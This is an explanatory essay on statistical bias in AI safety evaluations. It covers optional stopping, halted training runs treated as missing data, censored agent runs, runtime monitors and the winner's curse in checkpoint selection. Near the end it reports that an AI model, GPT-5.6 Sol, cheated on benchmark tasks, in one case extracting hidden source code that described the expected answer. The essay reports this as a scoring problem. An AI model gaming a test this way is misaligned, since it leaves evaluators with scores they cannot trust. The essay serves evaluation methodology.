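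Some stopping rules make the choice of prior more important. de Heide and Grünwald ran simulations in which the true effect was fixed instead of drawn from the prior. With a fixed number of observations, the reported odds were somewhat miscalibrated. When they stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1, the miscalibration was much worse, and the reported odds were too high on average.

They mainly criticise default priors, which researchers choose for mathematical convenience. One popular default prior gives a new fertiliser a better than one in 20 chance of making two-metre corn grow six metres taller. A simulation that draws true effects from such a prior can confirm the mathematics, but few researchers would expect real effects to follow that prior.

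Some default priors, such as Jeffreys' prior for an unknown rate, also depend on the stopping rule, so the principle doesn't hold for them. With five violations in 400 attempts, Jeffreys' prior gives a posterior mean of 1.37% if the team planned 400 attempts, and 1.25% if it planned to stop at the fifth violation. de Heide and Grünwald accept that someone who truly believes a prior can ignore the stopping rule, but they say even that person should check what happens if the prior is slightly wrong, and that stopping early makes the answer more sensitive to such an error. This sensitivity seems the strongest objection for a safety team, since it applies even when the record is complete.

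### Two scientists with the same sample size

A simulation by Anderson and colleagues (2021) also shows the distinction between a population and a single case. Two scientists sampled from the same populations. The first stopped when a Bayes factor crossed a threshold in either direction, and the second stopped at the same moment without looking at any results, so their samples were always the same size. The first scientist's estimates tended to be larger than the second's when there was a real effect and the first scientist reached a demanding threshold, but smaller when the effect was medium-sized and the first scientist never reached the threshold.

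Anderson and colleagues conclude that the public should trust the second scientist more. In the comments on Andrew Gelman's blog post *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, a reader objects to a similar simulation in which the true effect is zero. He says that the simulation measures errors at only one effect size, and that the bias may disappear if the effects are drawn from the prior. Another commenter replies that real priors never match the true distribution of effects exactly. Both are right about the average they have in mind, but a regulator deciding about a particular model has more reason to worry about the bias at a fixed effect size.

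*Distorting Effects of Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors are Minimal* reruns the simulation with a minimum sample size, reasonable thresholds and full reporting of studies that never reach a threshold. The bias is then much smaller, and it disappears when a proper meta-analysis combines the samples. But a team with only one stopped test can't do this, because it has no other sample to combine. The second scientist's data are like the fresh batch recommended in the previous section, and using both samples would be better than discarding either.

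### How optstop decides

Pilditch's August 2026 paper uses a hierarchical model to judge whether an estimate is precise enough. The model estimates each prompt's rate and the spread of rates across prompts together. It assumes that each prompt's rate, on a log-odds scale, comes from a bell curve whose centre and width are unknown. If a prompt has few answers, its estimate moves towards the average of the others.

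The software's stopping rules can end the repeats of one prompt or the whole test for a group of prompts. By default, it stops when a 97% credible interval is less than five percentage points wide. In case that would take too many trials, a second rule stops sampling when the interval is barely shrinking. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says that if neither rule applies, the test runs to its full planned length.

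The nine validation settings covered three kinds of scoring at low, middle and high performance, nearly all with 200 prompts and ten repetitions of each. The software recorded when it would have stopped but let the tests finish. Stopping then would have avoided an average of 95% of trials for continuous scores, 75% for graded scores and 73% for yes-or-no scores. The largest difference between the score at the stopping point and the score from the full test was 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. An error of that size is small relative to a score of 83%, but it could decide whether a model meets a 2% safety limit.

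These comparisons also understate the error, because the shortened result shares some answers with the full result. In simulations where Pilditch knew the true rate, 94% intervals contained that rate only about 80% of the time. He attributes this to the limited sample sizes.

Strictly, the stopping rule principle applies only to the model for whole groups, because that model has a fixed prior. For single prompts, optstop adjusts the prior to the answers already received. Pilditch acknowledges this and argues that the adjustment fades as answers accumulate. The default group prior is set for success rates between 5% and 95%, which suits ability tests better than violation rates. The model also can't estimate a rate below 0.25% for any prompt, so it can't measure very rare violations.

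### When precision depends on the estimate

Stopping once the interval is narrow enough avoids selecting lucky readings if the interval's width is unrelated to the estimate. In a second simulation by Anderson and colleagues, the first scientist stopped once the estimated effect had stabilized, and the two scientists' results were nearly identical.

Violation rates are harder because the precision of an estimate depends on the rate itself. An ordinary 95% interval of plus or minus 2.5 percentage points requires about 1,540 prompts at a rate of 50%, 550 at 10% and 120 at 2%.

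Suppose a team tests a model with a true violation rate of 3%. It checks after 120 prompts and stops if the ordinary interval is that narrow, which requires two or fewer violations. Otherwise it continues to 300 prompts. About 30% of tests stop at 120, with an average measured violation rate of 1.25%. The rest average 3.30%, and all the tests together average 2.69%. The team didn't intend to stop on good results, but its rule is almost the same as the plan in the previous section that passed a model with at most one violation in 120 prompts.

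The extra caution that optstop applies to scores below 1% helps with very rare violations, but not when a model's estimated violation rate is 2% or 3%, which may be close to the limit. Because optstop doesn't apply the same caution to high scores, the protection also depends on how the team codes its results. A model with a violation rate of 0.5% gets the protection if the team counts violations, but not if the team counts safe answers, which gives a score of 99.5%.

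Finally, optstop assumes that the model doesn't change during the test and that the prompts arrive in random order. If the provider adds a new safety filter halfway through, the early and late answers come from different systems. More generally, Gelman points out that an analyst can ignore a results-based stopping rule only if the statistical model allows for change over time.

The rate may change between checkpoints during a training run. The stopping rule still cancels out of the posterior if the analyst has all the readings, but any estimate for a checkpoint after the stop depends on an assumption about how training changes the model.

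## Comparing training runs that ended at different times

A developer that has trained many runs with the same recipe can estimate what would have happened to the halted runs by looking at the ones that continued. This is harder if the developer chose which runs to halt by their safety scores, because the halted runs then differ from the ones that continued.

Suppose a team starts 100 runs that differ only in their random seeds. At step 1, half have a measured rate of 2% and half have a rate of 10%, on tests large enough to make chance error negligible. The team halts a random 80% of the low-rate runs and continues all the others. Training from step 1 to step 2 raises the true rate of every continued run by two percentage points, and would have raised the halted runs' rates by the same amount.

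| Group | Runs | Rate at step 1 | Rate at step 2 | Step 2 reading exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, halted | 40 | 2% | 4% | No |
| Low, continued | 10 | 2% | 4% | Yes |
| High, continued | 50 | 10% | 12% | Yes |

The true average at step 2 is 8%, but the 60 surviving runs average (10 × 4% + 50 × 12%)/60, or 10.7%. The average seems to have risen from 6% to 10.7%, more than twice the real increase of 2 points. Another team that used the same recipe but halted no runs would report 8%, and its recipe would look safer than the first team's.

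A common fix is to carry the last reading forward, using a halted run's final reading in place of all its later ones. The 40 halted runs then count as 2% at step 2, and the average is 7.2%. This average is too low because the method assumes that a halted run's reading would not have changed.

When tests are small, carrying readings forward also keeps their chance errors. For the earlier model with a constant 10% rate, runs that stopped on a favourable reading would be recorded at an average of 4.4% at every later step.

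### Three reasons for a missing reading

Medical statisticians have the same problem when participants leave a study. They classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. *On random sample size, ignorability, ancillarity, completeness, separability, and degeneracy* (Molenberghs, Kenward and colleagues, 2014) applies this classification to sequential trials as well as to dropout.

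Data are missing completely at random if the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on any of the values, recorded or not. The average of the surviving runs is reliable only if this condition holds. A stop set by the compute budget can meet it. If the team had run out of computing time and halted 40 of the 100 runs by lottery, the survivors would have included about 30 low runs and 30 high ones, with an average close to 8%. But a compute budget doesn't guarantee random stopping. If models that write longer answers use up their budget sooner and also tend to violate more often, the budget removes the worse runs first.

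Data are missing at random if the chance that a value is missing depends only on recorded values. The name is confusing because whether a run ends can be closely related to its readings. In the worked example, a run with a reading of 2% has an 80% chance of ending, and a run with a reading of 10% has no chance of ending. But among runs with the same reading, which ones end is random, so the ten surviving low runs are a fair sample of all fifty low runs.

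Data are missing not at random if the chance that a value is missing still depends on the value itself after accounting for everything recorded. Suppose the engineers read transcripts from the low runs and halted the 40 that worried them, without logging why. If their worries were justified, those runs might have reached 6% at step 2 instead of 4%, for a true average of 8.8%. The recorded readings would be the same as before, so any method that gave 8% would still give 8%.

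The timing of tests raises a similar problem. According to *Ignorability for general longitudinal data*, an analyst can ignore the timing if it depends only on earlier test times and readings, but not if the timing and the readings have related hidden causes. An analyst therefore can't ignore the timing when a team tests a run early because of an unlogged worry, even if the team never halts the run.

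### A sequential trial as missing data

Molenberghs and colleagues treat a trial that may stop after n of 2n planned measurements as one in which the last n may be missing. The probability of stopping is

F(α + β × average so far),

where F is a curve rising from 0 to 1, and α and β set its position and steepness. If β is zero, the results don't affect the stop, and the unseen measurements are missing completely at random. If β is anything else, they are missing at random, because the stop depends on measurements in the record. As β grows without limit, the curve becomes a step, and the trial follows a strict threshold like those in earlier sections.

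When the decision to stop depends only on recorded answers, the stopping rule cancels out, as in the Bayesian calculation in the previous section. Statisticians call this ignorability. It holds for Bayesian and likelihood methods when data are missing at random, but an ordinary average can still be biased.

In a simple sequential trial, that bias shrinks as the sample grows, because every measurement has the same expected value and the unseen ones would have resembled the others. *On the sample mean after a group sequential trial* (2017) finds that ordinary confidence intervals are sometimes justified in large trials with several looks. The bias in the average of surviving runs doesn't shrink as runs are added. With a million runs in the same proportions, the survivors would still average 10.7%, because a run's step 1 reading predicts its step 2 reading, and the team used the step 1 reading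 to decide whether to collect the step 2 reading.

### Weighting the runs that continued

Inverse-probability weighting counts each surviving run as 1 divided by its probability of surviving. A low run had a one in five chance, so each of the ten survivors counts five times, once for itself and four times for halted runs like it. The high runs count once. The weighted average is

(10 × 5 × 4% + 50 × 1 × 12%) / (10 × 5 + 50 × 1) = 8%.

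The team can estimate the 80% chance of halting from the record, where 10 of 50 low runs continued, even if it didn't set that chance in advance. If halting depended on several recorded measures, the team can fit a regression that predicts continuation from all of them.

When a run has passed several decisions, the analyst multiplies the weights from each decision, as *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) does for patients followed over time. A run that had a 20% chance of passing one decision and a 50% chance of passing the next gets a weight of 5 × 2, or 10. Weights can become very large when there are many decisions. With an 80% chance of continuing at each of 20 checkpoints, a run that reaches the end has a weight of about 87.

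Large weights make the estimate less precise, because a few runs have to represent many others. A rough measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100²/300, so the 60 surviving runs give about as much precision as 33 equally weighted runs. If only one of the 50 low runs had survived, with a weight of 50, the effective sample size would be about four.

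The method assumes that the record includes everything that affected both the decision to stop a run and the later readings. *Improving Longitudinal Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) states the medical version of this assumption, which is that a patient's probability of remaining in the trial does not depend on future outcomes, given the patient's treatment and history so far. The method also assumes that every kind of run had some chance of continuing.

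The same medical paper uses weights for patients who stay in a study but stop following the treatment plan. The analyst ends these patients' records when they deviate from the plan, which is called artificial censoring. If some training runs changed recipe midway, a developer could use this method to estimate how the original recipe would have performed. The developer would cut off each run when its training data changed, then give more weight to similar runs that continued unchanged.

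### Modelling the readings instead

A likelihood-based mixed model describes how readings change during training and gives each run its own level, and sometimes its own slope. The analyst fits the model by choosing the parameter values that make the recorded readings most probable, including the early readings from halted runs. If the data are missing at random, the analyst does not need the probabilities of halting, but the model must correctly describe how later readings depend on earlier ones.

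With two checkpoints, the calculation can be done by hand. The surviving runs averaged 8.7% at step 1, while all 100 runs averaged 6%, so the survivors started 2.7 points too high. Among the survivors, a run that was one point higher at step 1 was also one point higher at step 2. The estimate for all runs is therefore

10.7% − 1 × (8.7% − 6%) = 8%.

Molenberghs and colleagues give the general formula and call the result a "prediction corrected sample average". If early readings did not predict later ones, the multiplier would be 0 instead of 1, and the survivors' average would need no correction.

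Doubly robust methods combine predictions with weights, and need only one of the two to be right. Suppose the analyst wrongly predicts that low runs will stay at 2% and correctly predicts 12% for high runs. The predictions average 7%. The ten surviving low runs are two points higher than predicted, and each has a weight of five, so the correction is 10 × 5 × 2/100, or one point. The estimate is again 8%. If the predictions had been right, the errors would have been zero, so incorrect weights would not have changed the estimate. But neither the predictions nor the weights can correct for stopping decisions based on worries that were not recorded.

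### When the record leaves out the reason

Two kinds of model try to allow for such worries. Both begin with the joint probability of the readings, y, and the stopping time, c. Molenberghs and colleagues write it in two ways:

f(y, c) = f(y) × f(c | y) = f(y | c) × f(c).

The middle expression is a selection model, which describes how all runs behave and how their readings affect when they stop. The expression on the right is a pattern-mixture model, which groups the runs by when they stopped and describes each group separately.

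A joint model of readings and stopping time often links the two through a hidden quantity. For example, each run might have its own tendency to deteriorate, which raises its later violation rate and also makes engineers more likely to halt it. Analysts usually assume that once this tendency is known, the stopping time gives no further information about the readings. They must also choose the shape of the tendency's distribution, often a bell curve.

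Such a model can be useful if each halted run has several readings, since a run that was already getting worse gives some evidence about its tendency to deteriorate. In the worked example, each halted run has only one reading, so the data contain no information about how fast those runs would have deteriorated, and the model's answer comes from its assumptions. Verbeke and Molenberghs (2010), in *Arbitrariness of models for augmented and coarse data*, warn more generally that statistical models often extend beyond the available data.

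The pattern-mixture version makes the gap easier to see. If the halted runs would have averaged m at step 2, the average for all 100 runs is

0.4 × m + 0.1 × 4% + 0.5 × 12% = 6.4% + 0.4m.

The record contains everything except m, which the analyst has to supply, usually by assuming how the halted runs relate to the others.

| Assumption about the halted runs | Their rate at step 2 | Average of all runs |
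|---|---|---|
| They stay at their last reading | 2% | 7.2% |
| They rise as much as the low runs that continued | 4% | 8.0% |
| They rise twice as much | 6% | 8.8% |
| They become as bad as the high runs | 12% | 11.2% |

Trying a range of assumptions like this is called a sensitivity analysis. It is often most useful to work backwards from a decision. If the team wants to know whether the recipe's average is below 10%, the answer is yes unless the halted runs would have averaged 9% or more. Someone who knows the runs can then judge whether a rise from 2% to 9% is believable. With no assumption, m could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, which puts the average between 6.4% and 46.4%.

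Comparing how well models fit the data can't show which row is right. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that any model in which data are missing not at random has a counterpart in which they are missing at random and which fits the recorded data equally well. The two models differ in their predictions for the unseen values. In the example, one could predict 4% for the halted runs and the other 6%, while both fit the recorded readings equally well.

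More runs don't help either. Goetghebeur, Molenberghs and Kenward (2020), in *Sense and sensitivity when intended data are missing*, distinguish imprecision, which usually shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, from uncertainty caused by missing data. With 10,000 runs in the same proportions, the confidence interval around each average in the table would be narrower, but the averages would be just as far apart. *Missing data and sensitivity analysis for binary data* points out that larger trials can detect smaller differences, so if they analyse only complete cases, even a small amount of missing data can overturn their conclusions.

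A training team's easiest remedy is probably to write down its concern when it halts a run. A note such as "transcripts look evasive" can help, provided that some runs with similar notes continue.

### A threshold that halts every low run

If the team had halted all 50 low runs, only the high runs would reach step 2, and their average would be 12%. A low run's probability of surviving would be zero, so its weight would be 1/0, which is undefined, and no low run would remain to be weighted.

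The stop still depends only on recorded readings, so the data are still missing at random. But positivity, the requirement that every kind of run has some chance of continuing, does not hold. *Inverse-Probability-Weighted Kernel Estimation of Regression Derivatives Under Missing-at-Random Responses* calls positivity "an identification condition, not merely a technical boundedness assumption", meaning that without it the data don't determine the answer. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) compared prediction methods on public datasets but left out two in which the estimated chance of remaining uncensored fell to zero, partly because weighting would have been unstable.

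A mixed model would still produce an estimate by extrapolating from the high runs, which rose from 10% to 12%. If training adds two points to any run, the low runs would have reached 4% and the average would be 8%. If training instead multiplies any rate by 1.2, they would have reached 2.4%, for an average of 7.2%. Both assumptions fit the surviving runs perfectly. As Molenberghs and colleagues explain, a likelihood model avoids the undefined weights but replaces them with assumptions that nobody can check against the data.

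Strict cut-offs are common in searches for good training settings. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) describes Hyperband, which trains a random set of candidate models in parallel and repeatedly stops a large fraction of them based on their early performance. If such a search kept the runs with the lowest violation rates, it would bias the average rate among the remaining runs downward. In the example, keeping only the low runs gives an average of 4% at step 2 instead of 8%.

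To estimate how the discarded runs would have ended, the analyst must make assumptions about learning curves, which plot performance against training time. Two runs' curves can cross, so a run that is behind at first can finish ahead. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) notes that nobody knows how often this happens in general, and that models that extrapolate the curves can rely on strong assumptions.

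*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) points out that searches of this kind continue or stop a run based on how it compares with the others in the same search. A run with a reading of 5% might therefore continue among weak competitors but be stopped among strong ones. This helps if a developer has logs from many searches and assigned candidates to them at random. Runs with middling readings will then have continued in some searches and stopped in others, which allows weighting. But runs with very poor readings may never have continued in any search.

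That paper also tests how well a run's own early measurements predict its outcome. It warns that even strong early prediction is not evidence that automatic termination is safe without human oversight. A developer who acts on such predictions also stops collecting the outcomes that would show when those predictions are wrong.

### Agent runs that end early

The same methods apply to evaluations of AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps. An evaluation may follow each agent until its first violation or a step limit. If an agent reaches the limit without a violation, the time of its first violation is censored.

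Suppose 10 of 100 agent runs commit a violation in the first ten steps. Another 40 then end because they were randomly assigned a smaller step budget. The remaining 50 continue to step 20, and 10 of them commit a violation. Dividing 20 violations by 100 runs gives 20%, which counts the short runs as safe for steps they never took. Leaving out the short runs gives 20/60, or 33%, which is too high because it discards 40 runs that were safe for ten steps.

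The Kaplan–Meier method calculates the risk in each period among the runs still under observation. The chance of getting through the first ten steps without a violation is 90/100, and the chance of getting through the next ten is 40/50. Multiplying them gives 0.72, so an estimated 28% of runs would commit a violation by step 20. But if a monitor had ended the 40 runs because they looked dangerous, and half of them would have committed a violation by step 20 had they continued, the true figure would be 40%.

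*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method to study when agents first make a claim that ends their run, and treats runs with no such claim within 20 steps as censored. It also models the chance of a claim at each step. Because no run continues past step 20, estimating what the agents would do later requires extrapolation, as it does when training stops at a strict threshold.

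In some evaluations, the evaluator can choose the censoring. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) count how many responses a model gives to the same prompt before one is unsafe. Before sampling, they limit the number of responses to each prompt. The limit can depend on the prompt but not on the responses, so they know the weights exactly. The result is a lower bound on the number of responses before an unsafe one, which should hold for a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%.

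Their guarantee becomes looser as the largest weight grows. With 10,000 prompts for calibration and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, their formula subtracts 4.6 percentage points from the 90% if every weight is 1, and 12.8 points if the largest weight is 5. Their preferred design therefore caps the weights.

### Budgets, broken outputs and monitors

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish between endings imposed from outside and endings the agent causes. They count a fixed step budget as administrative censoring because the evaluator sets it without regard to how the run is going. An ending caused by the agent's own malformed output is informative, because agents that produce such output may also be worse at the task. An ending is also informative when a monitor stops runs that are likely to fail.

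Of 500 trials on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, 163 finished with a known outcome, 145 reached the step limit and 192 ended in malformed output. The runs that reached the limit lasted 30 steps, while completed runs averaged about 10, so their tasks were probably harder. Analysing only completed runs would have left out most of the difficult cases.

Raghu and colleagues kept the runs that reached the limit and excluded the 192 with malformed output. The exclusion is consistent with their assumptions, but it doesn't make the remaining 308 runs representative of all 500. They acknowledge that informative endings need other methods, such as inverse-probability weighting or doubly robust estimation. Those methods would work only if the recorded data account for which agents produce malformed output and some runs similar to the excluded ones finish normally.

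Whether these outcomes are missing depends on the question. If a customer wants to know how often the agent completes a purchase within 30 steps in this set-up, every outcome is known, since reaching the limit and producing malformed output both count as failures. If a researcher wants to know how often the agent would succeed with more time and an interface more tolerant of malformed output, outcomes are missing for 337 of the 500 runs. Without further assumptions, that success rate could lie anywhere in a range 67 percentage points wide.

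Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, built a monitor that halts coding agents to save money. At step 5 and every third step afterwards, a small model reads the agent's three most recent actions and their results, and estimates the chance that the run will fail. The system ends the run if this estimate reaches a threshold, which they chose so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of successful runs in a calibration set.

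They tested the monitor by replaying finished runs, so they knew how each halted run would have ended. The table uses their results for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on two sets of software tasks.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro subset |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 425 | 213 |
| Runs halted | 9 | 70 |
| Halted runs that would have succeeded | 3 | 40 |
| Success rate if every run finishes | 72.0% | 67.6% |
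| Success rate with halted runs counted as failures | 71.3% | 48.8% |
| Success rate with halted runs left out | 72.8% | 72.7% |

On the Pro tasks, more than half of the halted runs would have succeeded. Counting all halted runs as failures makes the agent look far worse than it is, while excluding them makes it look somewhat better. The monitor stopped 27.8% of successful runs on Pro, compared with 1.0% on Verified. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs may be partly responsible, since the score is more likely to cross the threshold at some point when it is checked more times.

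In ordinary use, nobody would know how the halted runs would have ended. If the operator saves the monitor's scores, the outcomes are missing at random given those scores, because the scores alone determine whether a run is halted. But every run that crosses the threshold is halted, so no completed runs can be weighted to represent them. Letting a few randomly chosen runs continue past the threshold would solve this.

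### Three time horizons for one model

Evaluators face a similar choice when a model cheats, even if the run finishes. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes as how long humans take to complete tasks that an agent can complete half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

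| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules, given its tendency to break them, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means. Discarding the runs is an attempt to estimate what the model could have done if it hadn't cheated. Unlike the other two approaches, it treats the outcomes of those runs as missing.

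The 71-hour time horizon discards attempts in which the model cheated, so it is too long if the model mostly cheated when it would otherwise have failed. The 11.3-hour horizon counts those attempts as failures, which understates the model's ability if it often cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. The scores alone don't show which is true, though running the same tasks with cheating blocked might.

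Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Halting every low-scoring run creates the same problem, because no remaining attempt can represent the discarded ones and the estimate has to rely on extrapolation from other tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

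## Choosing a checkpoint by its safety score

A developer can also finish a training run, test every checkpoint and release the one with the best safety score. Nothing is censored, because the record includes any relapse. If the developer publishes all the readings, each one is right on average. The bias appears when the developer reports the lowest reading as that checkpoint's violation rate. This is the winner's curse, in which the best of several noisy readings tends to look better than the true value.

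Its size is easiest to derive for two checkpoints with the same true rate. Let a and b be their chance errors, normally distributed with standard error σ. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them:

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2.

The errors a and b average zero over many repetitions. Their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the average size of a normal error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, so a and b are 1.13σ apart on average. The lower error is half that distance below the average of the two, so the lower reading falls 0.56σ below the true rate on average.

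For k checkpoints, let Φ(x) be the probability that one error, measured in standard errors, is below x, and let φ(x) be the height of the bell curve there. All k errors exceed x with probability (1 − Φ(x))^k, so the lowest error has the average

∫ x × k × φ(x) × (1 − Φ(x))^(k−1) dx.

A computer can evaluate this for any k.

| Checkpoints (k) | Average of the lowest reading, in standard errors below the true rate |
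|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Most of the bias comes from the first few checkpoints compared. Going from one checkpoint to 20 adds 1.87 standard errors of bias, and going from 20 to 100 adds only another 0.64.

In the earlier example, the model's true violation rate stays at 10%. With 20 checkpoints and 100 fresh prompts for each, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the formula puts the average lowest reading at about 4.4%. The exact binomial answer is 4.8%, because a count of violations can't fall as far below its average as it can rise above it. The lowest reading is 5% or less in 69% of runs, the same share that stopped when the developers ended training at the first such reading. With 400 prompts per checkpoint, the lowest reading would average about 7.2%.

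### What the checkpoints share

When every checkpoint gets the same prompts, an easy set lowers all the readings but doesn't affect which is lowest. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, sharing prompts therefore multiplies the expected shortfall by √(1 − ρ). At the correlation of 0.44 in the earlier shared-prompt example, the lowest of the 20 readings averages 5.8% instead of 4.4%, and at 0.9 it averages 8.2%.

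This makes the winner's curse smaller but leaves the shared error in the final figure. Saving checkpoints more often also adds less bias than the table suggests, because checkpoints saved ten steps apart are nearly identical and mostly give the same answers.

Real checkpoints differ in their true rates, so the best reading is partly earned. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that separates the two parts. The best of k readings flatters its candidate by

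(1 − h) × σ × κ,

where κ is the number from the table, σ is now the standard deviation of the readings after removing shared error, and h is the share of their variance that comes from real differences.

Suppose the true rates of 20 checkpoints vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the team picks the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate. Testing each checkpoint on 400 prompts adds chance error with the same standard deviation, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of 2.1 points and the lowest averages 6.0%. Only half of that variance comes from real differences between checkpoints, so the chosen checkpoint's true rate averages 8.0%. With only 100 prompts per checkpoint, the lowest measured rate would fall to an average of 3.7%, while the chosen checkpoint's true rate would rise to an average of 8.7%.

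### What selection gained in fine-tuning runs

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much choosing a checkpoint helps in practice. Their main analysis covers 60 completed runs in which language models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned from worked mathematics problems. Each run had 10 to 31 checkpoints. They chose a checkpoint using a small validation set, then measured its accuracy on separate test questions.

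They compared three ways to choose a checkpoint. Accuracy selection takes the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly. Agreement selection takes the checkpoint that most often gives the most common answer among the checkpoints, so it needs no answer key. Loss selection, a common method that takes little compute, takes the checkpoint that assigns the highest probability to the reference answers. The table gives differences in test accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

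| Comparison | Accuracy selection | Agreement selection | Loss selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 310 validation examples instead of 32 | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| Against loss selection | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | – |
| Against keeping the last checkpoint | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

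With 32 examples, accuracy selection did 0.31 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint, though the interval includes zero. The extra validation data mostly made up that loss. Reporting only the first two rows would make accuracy selection look clearly worthwhile. The averages also hide a lot of variation. Accuracy selection beat the last checkpoint in 9 of 19 configurations and lost in the other 10.

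These were mostly new analyses of existing runs, so Chang and colleagues fixed a protocol and then trained 12 more models on common-sense questions. Selecting checkpoints by accuracy worked 0.87 points better with 1,024 validation questions than with 32, and it beat selecting by loss by 1.05 points. The gain over the last checkpoint was 0.09 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Any average benefit in these runs was probably small, though an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that selection is useless.

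They also measured how much the winner's curse inflates such gains. In 75 runs, they split the test questions in half 200 times and chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half. The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher than the last checkpoint on that half and 0.05 points higher on the other. Nearly all the apparent gain came from using the same questions to choose the checkpoint and to evaluate it. They call the gap between the halves, about 1.3 points, same-item optimism.

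Choosing checkpoints on about 36 questions also risks ranking them wrongly. On a larger test, the peak scores of Verma's search agent fell by 7 to 11 points and neighbouring checkpoints changed order, although the version that had looked best in its family stayed best.

Verma recommends using 500 questions to choose between checkpoints, which gives a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 4.4 points at an accuracy of 50%, and suggests that this can reveal a difference of 5 points. That seems slightly optimistic, because the difference between two independent scores has a margin of about 6.2 points. Detecting a 5-point difference therefore depends on giving both checkpoints the same questions, which cancels some of the error.

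### Loops that choose repeatedly

Hu and Tang studied systems that make selections repeatedly. In each of 20 generations, a language model writes four new versions of its own instructions, scores them on the same small set of questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying messages to a bank, and solving school mathematics problems. Hu and Tang measured the real gains on a separate set of 600 questions.

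| Questions in the selection set | Average real gain | Average amount by which the loop overstated it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.2 points | 10.8 points |
| 64 | 9.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 256 | 14.2 points | 1.8 points |

With 16 questions, the measured gain from a loop was typically 17 points when the real gain was about 6. The rows don't contain the same mix of runs, so test size may not explain all of the difference. A pre-registered comparison of matched loops also found a larger gap with fewer questions. The final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on a selection set of 16 questions than on unseen questions, and 1 to 5 points higher on a set of 256.

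The loops could report progress when there was none. In one experiment, a model started from instructions that were already good. On one of the two classification tasks, loops with 16 questions reported a gain of 12.5 points, while accuracy on unseen questions fell by 2.2 points. On the other, they reported a gain of 14.1 points, while accuracy on unseen questions stayed the same. Most rewrites after the first generation made the instructions worse, so many of the apparent improvements available to the loop were worse instructions that had scored well by chance.

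A rule that accepts only measured improvements adds to the bias. If a change is harmful by exactly one standard error, its measured effect is correct on average, but the measurements that show an improvement are too favorable by an average of about 1.5 standard errors.

Reusing the questions also reduces how much later changes overstate their gains, because once the loop has accepted a lucky version, later versions have to beat its inflated score. With 16 questions, changes made after an earlier acceptance overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points that the model predicts for fresh questions. The errors still accumulated, and the inflated score may also have blocked some real improvements. Hu and Tang could not tell how many, because the possible improvements were too small to distinguish from noise.

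### A correction that changes the question

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN for prompts and programs that developers have tuned on a benchmark. After tuning, the developer fixes a shortlist of candidates and takes questions that the tuning never used. SIREN randomly splits these questions into two parts. It uses the candidates' scores on one part to set weights, giving better candidates more weight, then takes the weighted average of their scores on the other part. It averages the results over ten such splits and calculates a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the weights and the scores.

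The researchers tested SIREN with 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, using two tuning methods and four budgets. Scoring the winner on the same questions used to select it gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method. SIREN's average was within 0.2 points of the reference value.

But the reference value is the performance of a rule that picks a candidate at random according to the weights, and the weights in these experiments were nearly equal. For example, candidates with accuracies of 30% and 40% would get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a winner that is truly better than average will exceed it. This real difference accounts for part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes estimation error with a difference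 between reporting rules.

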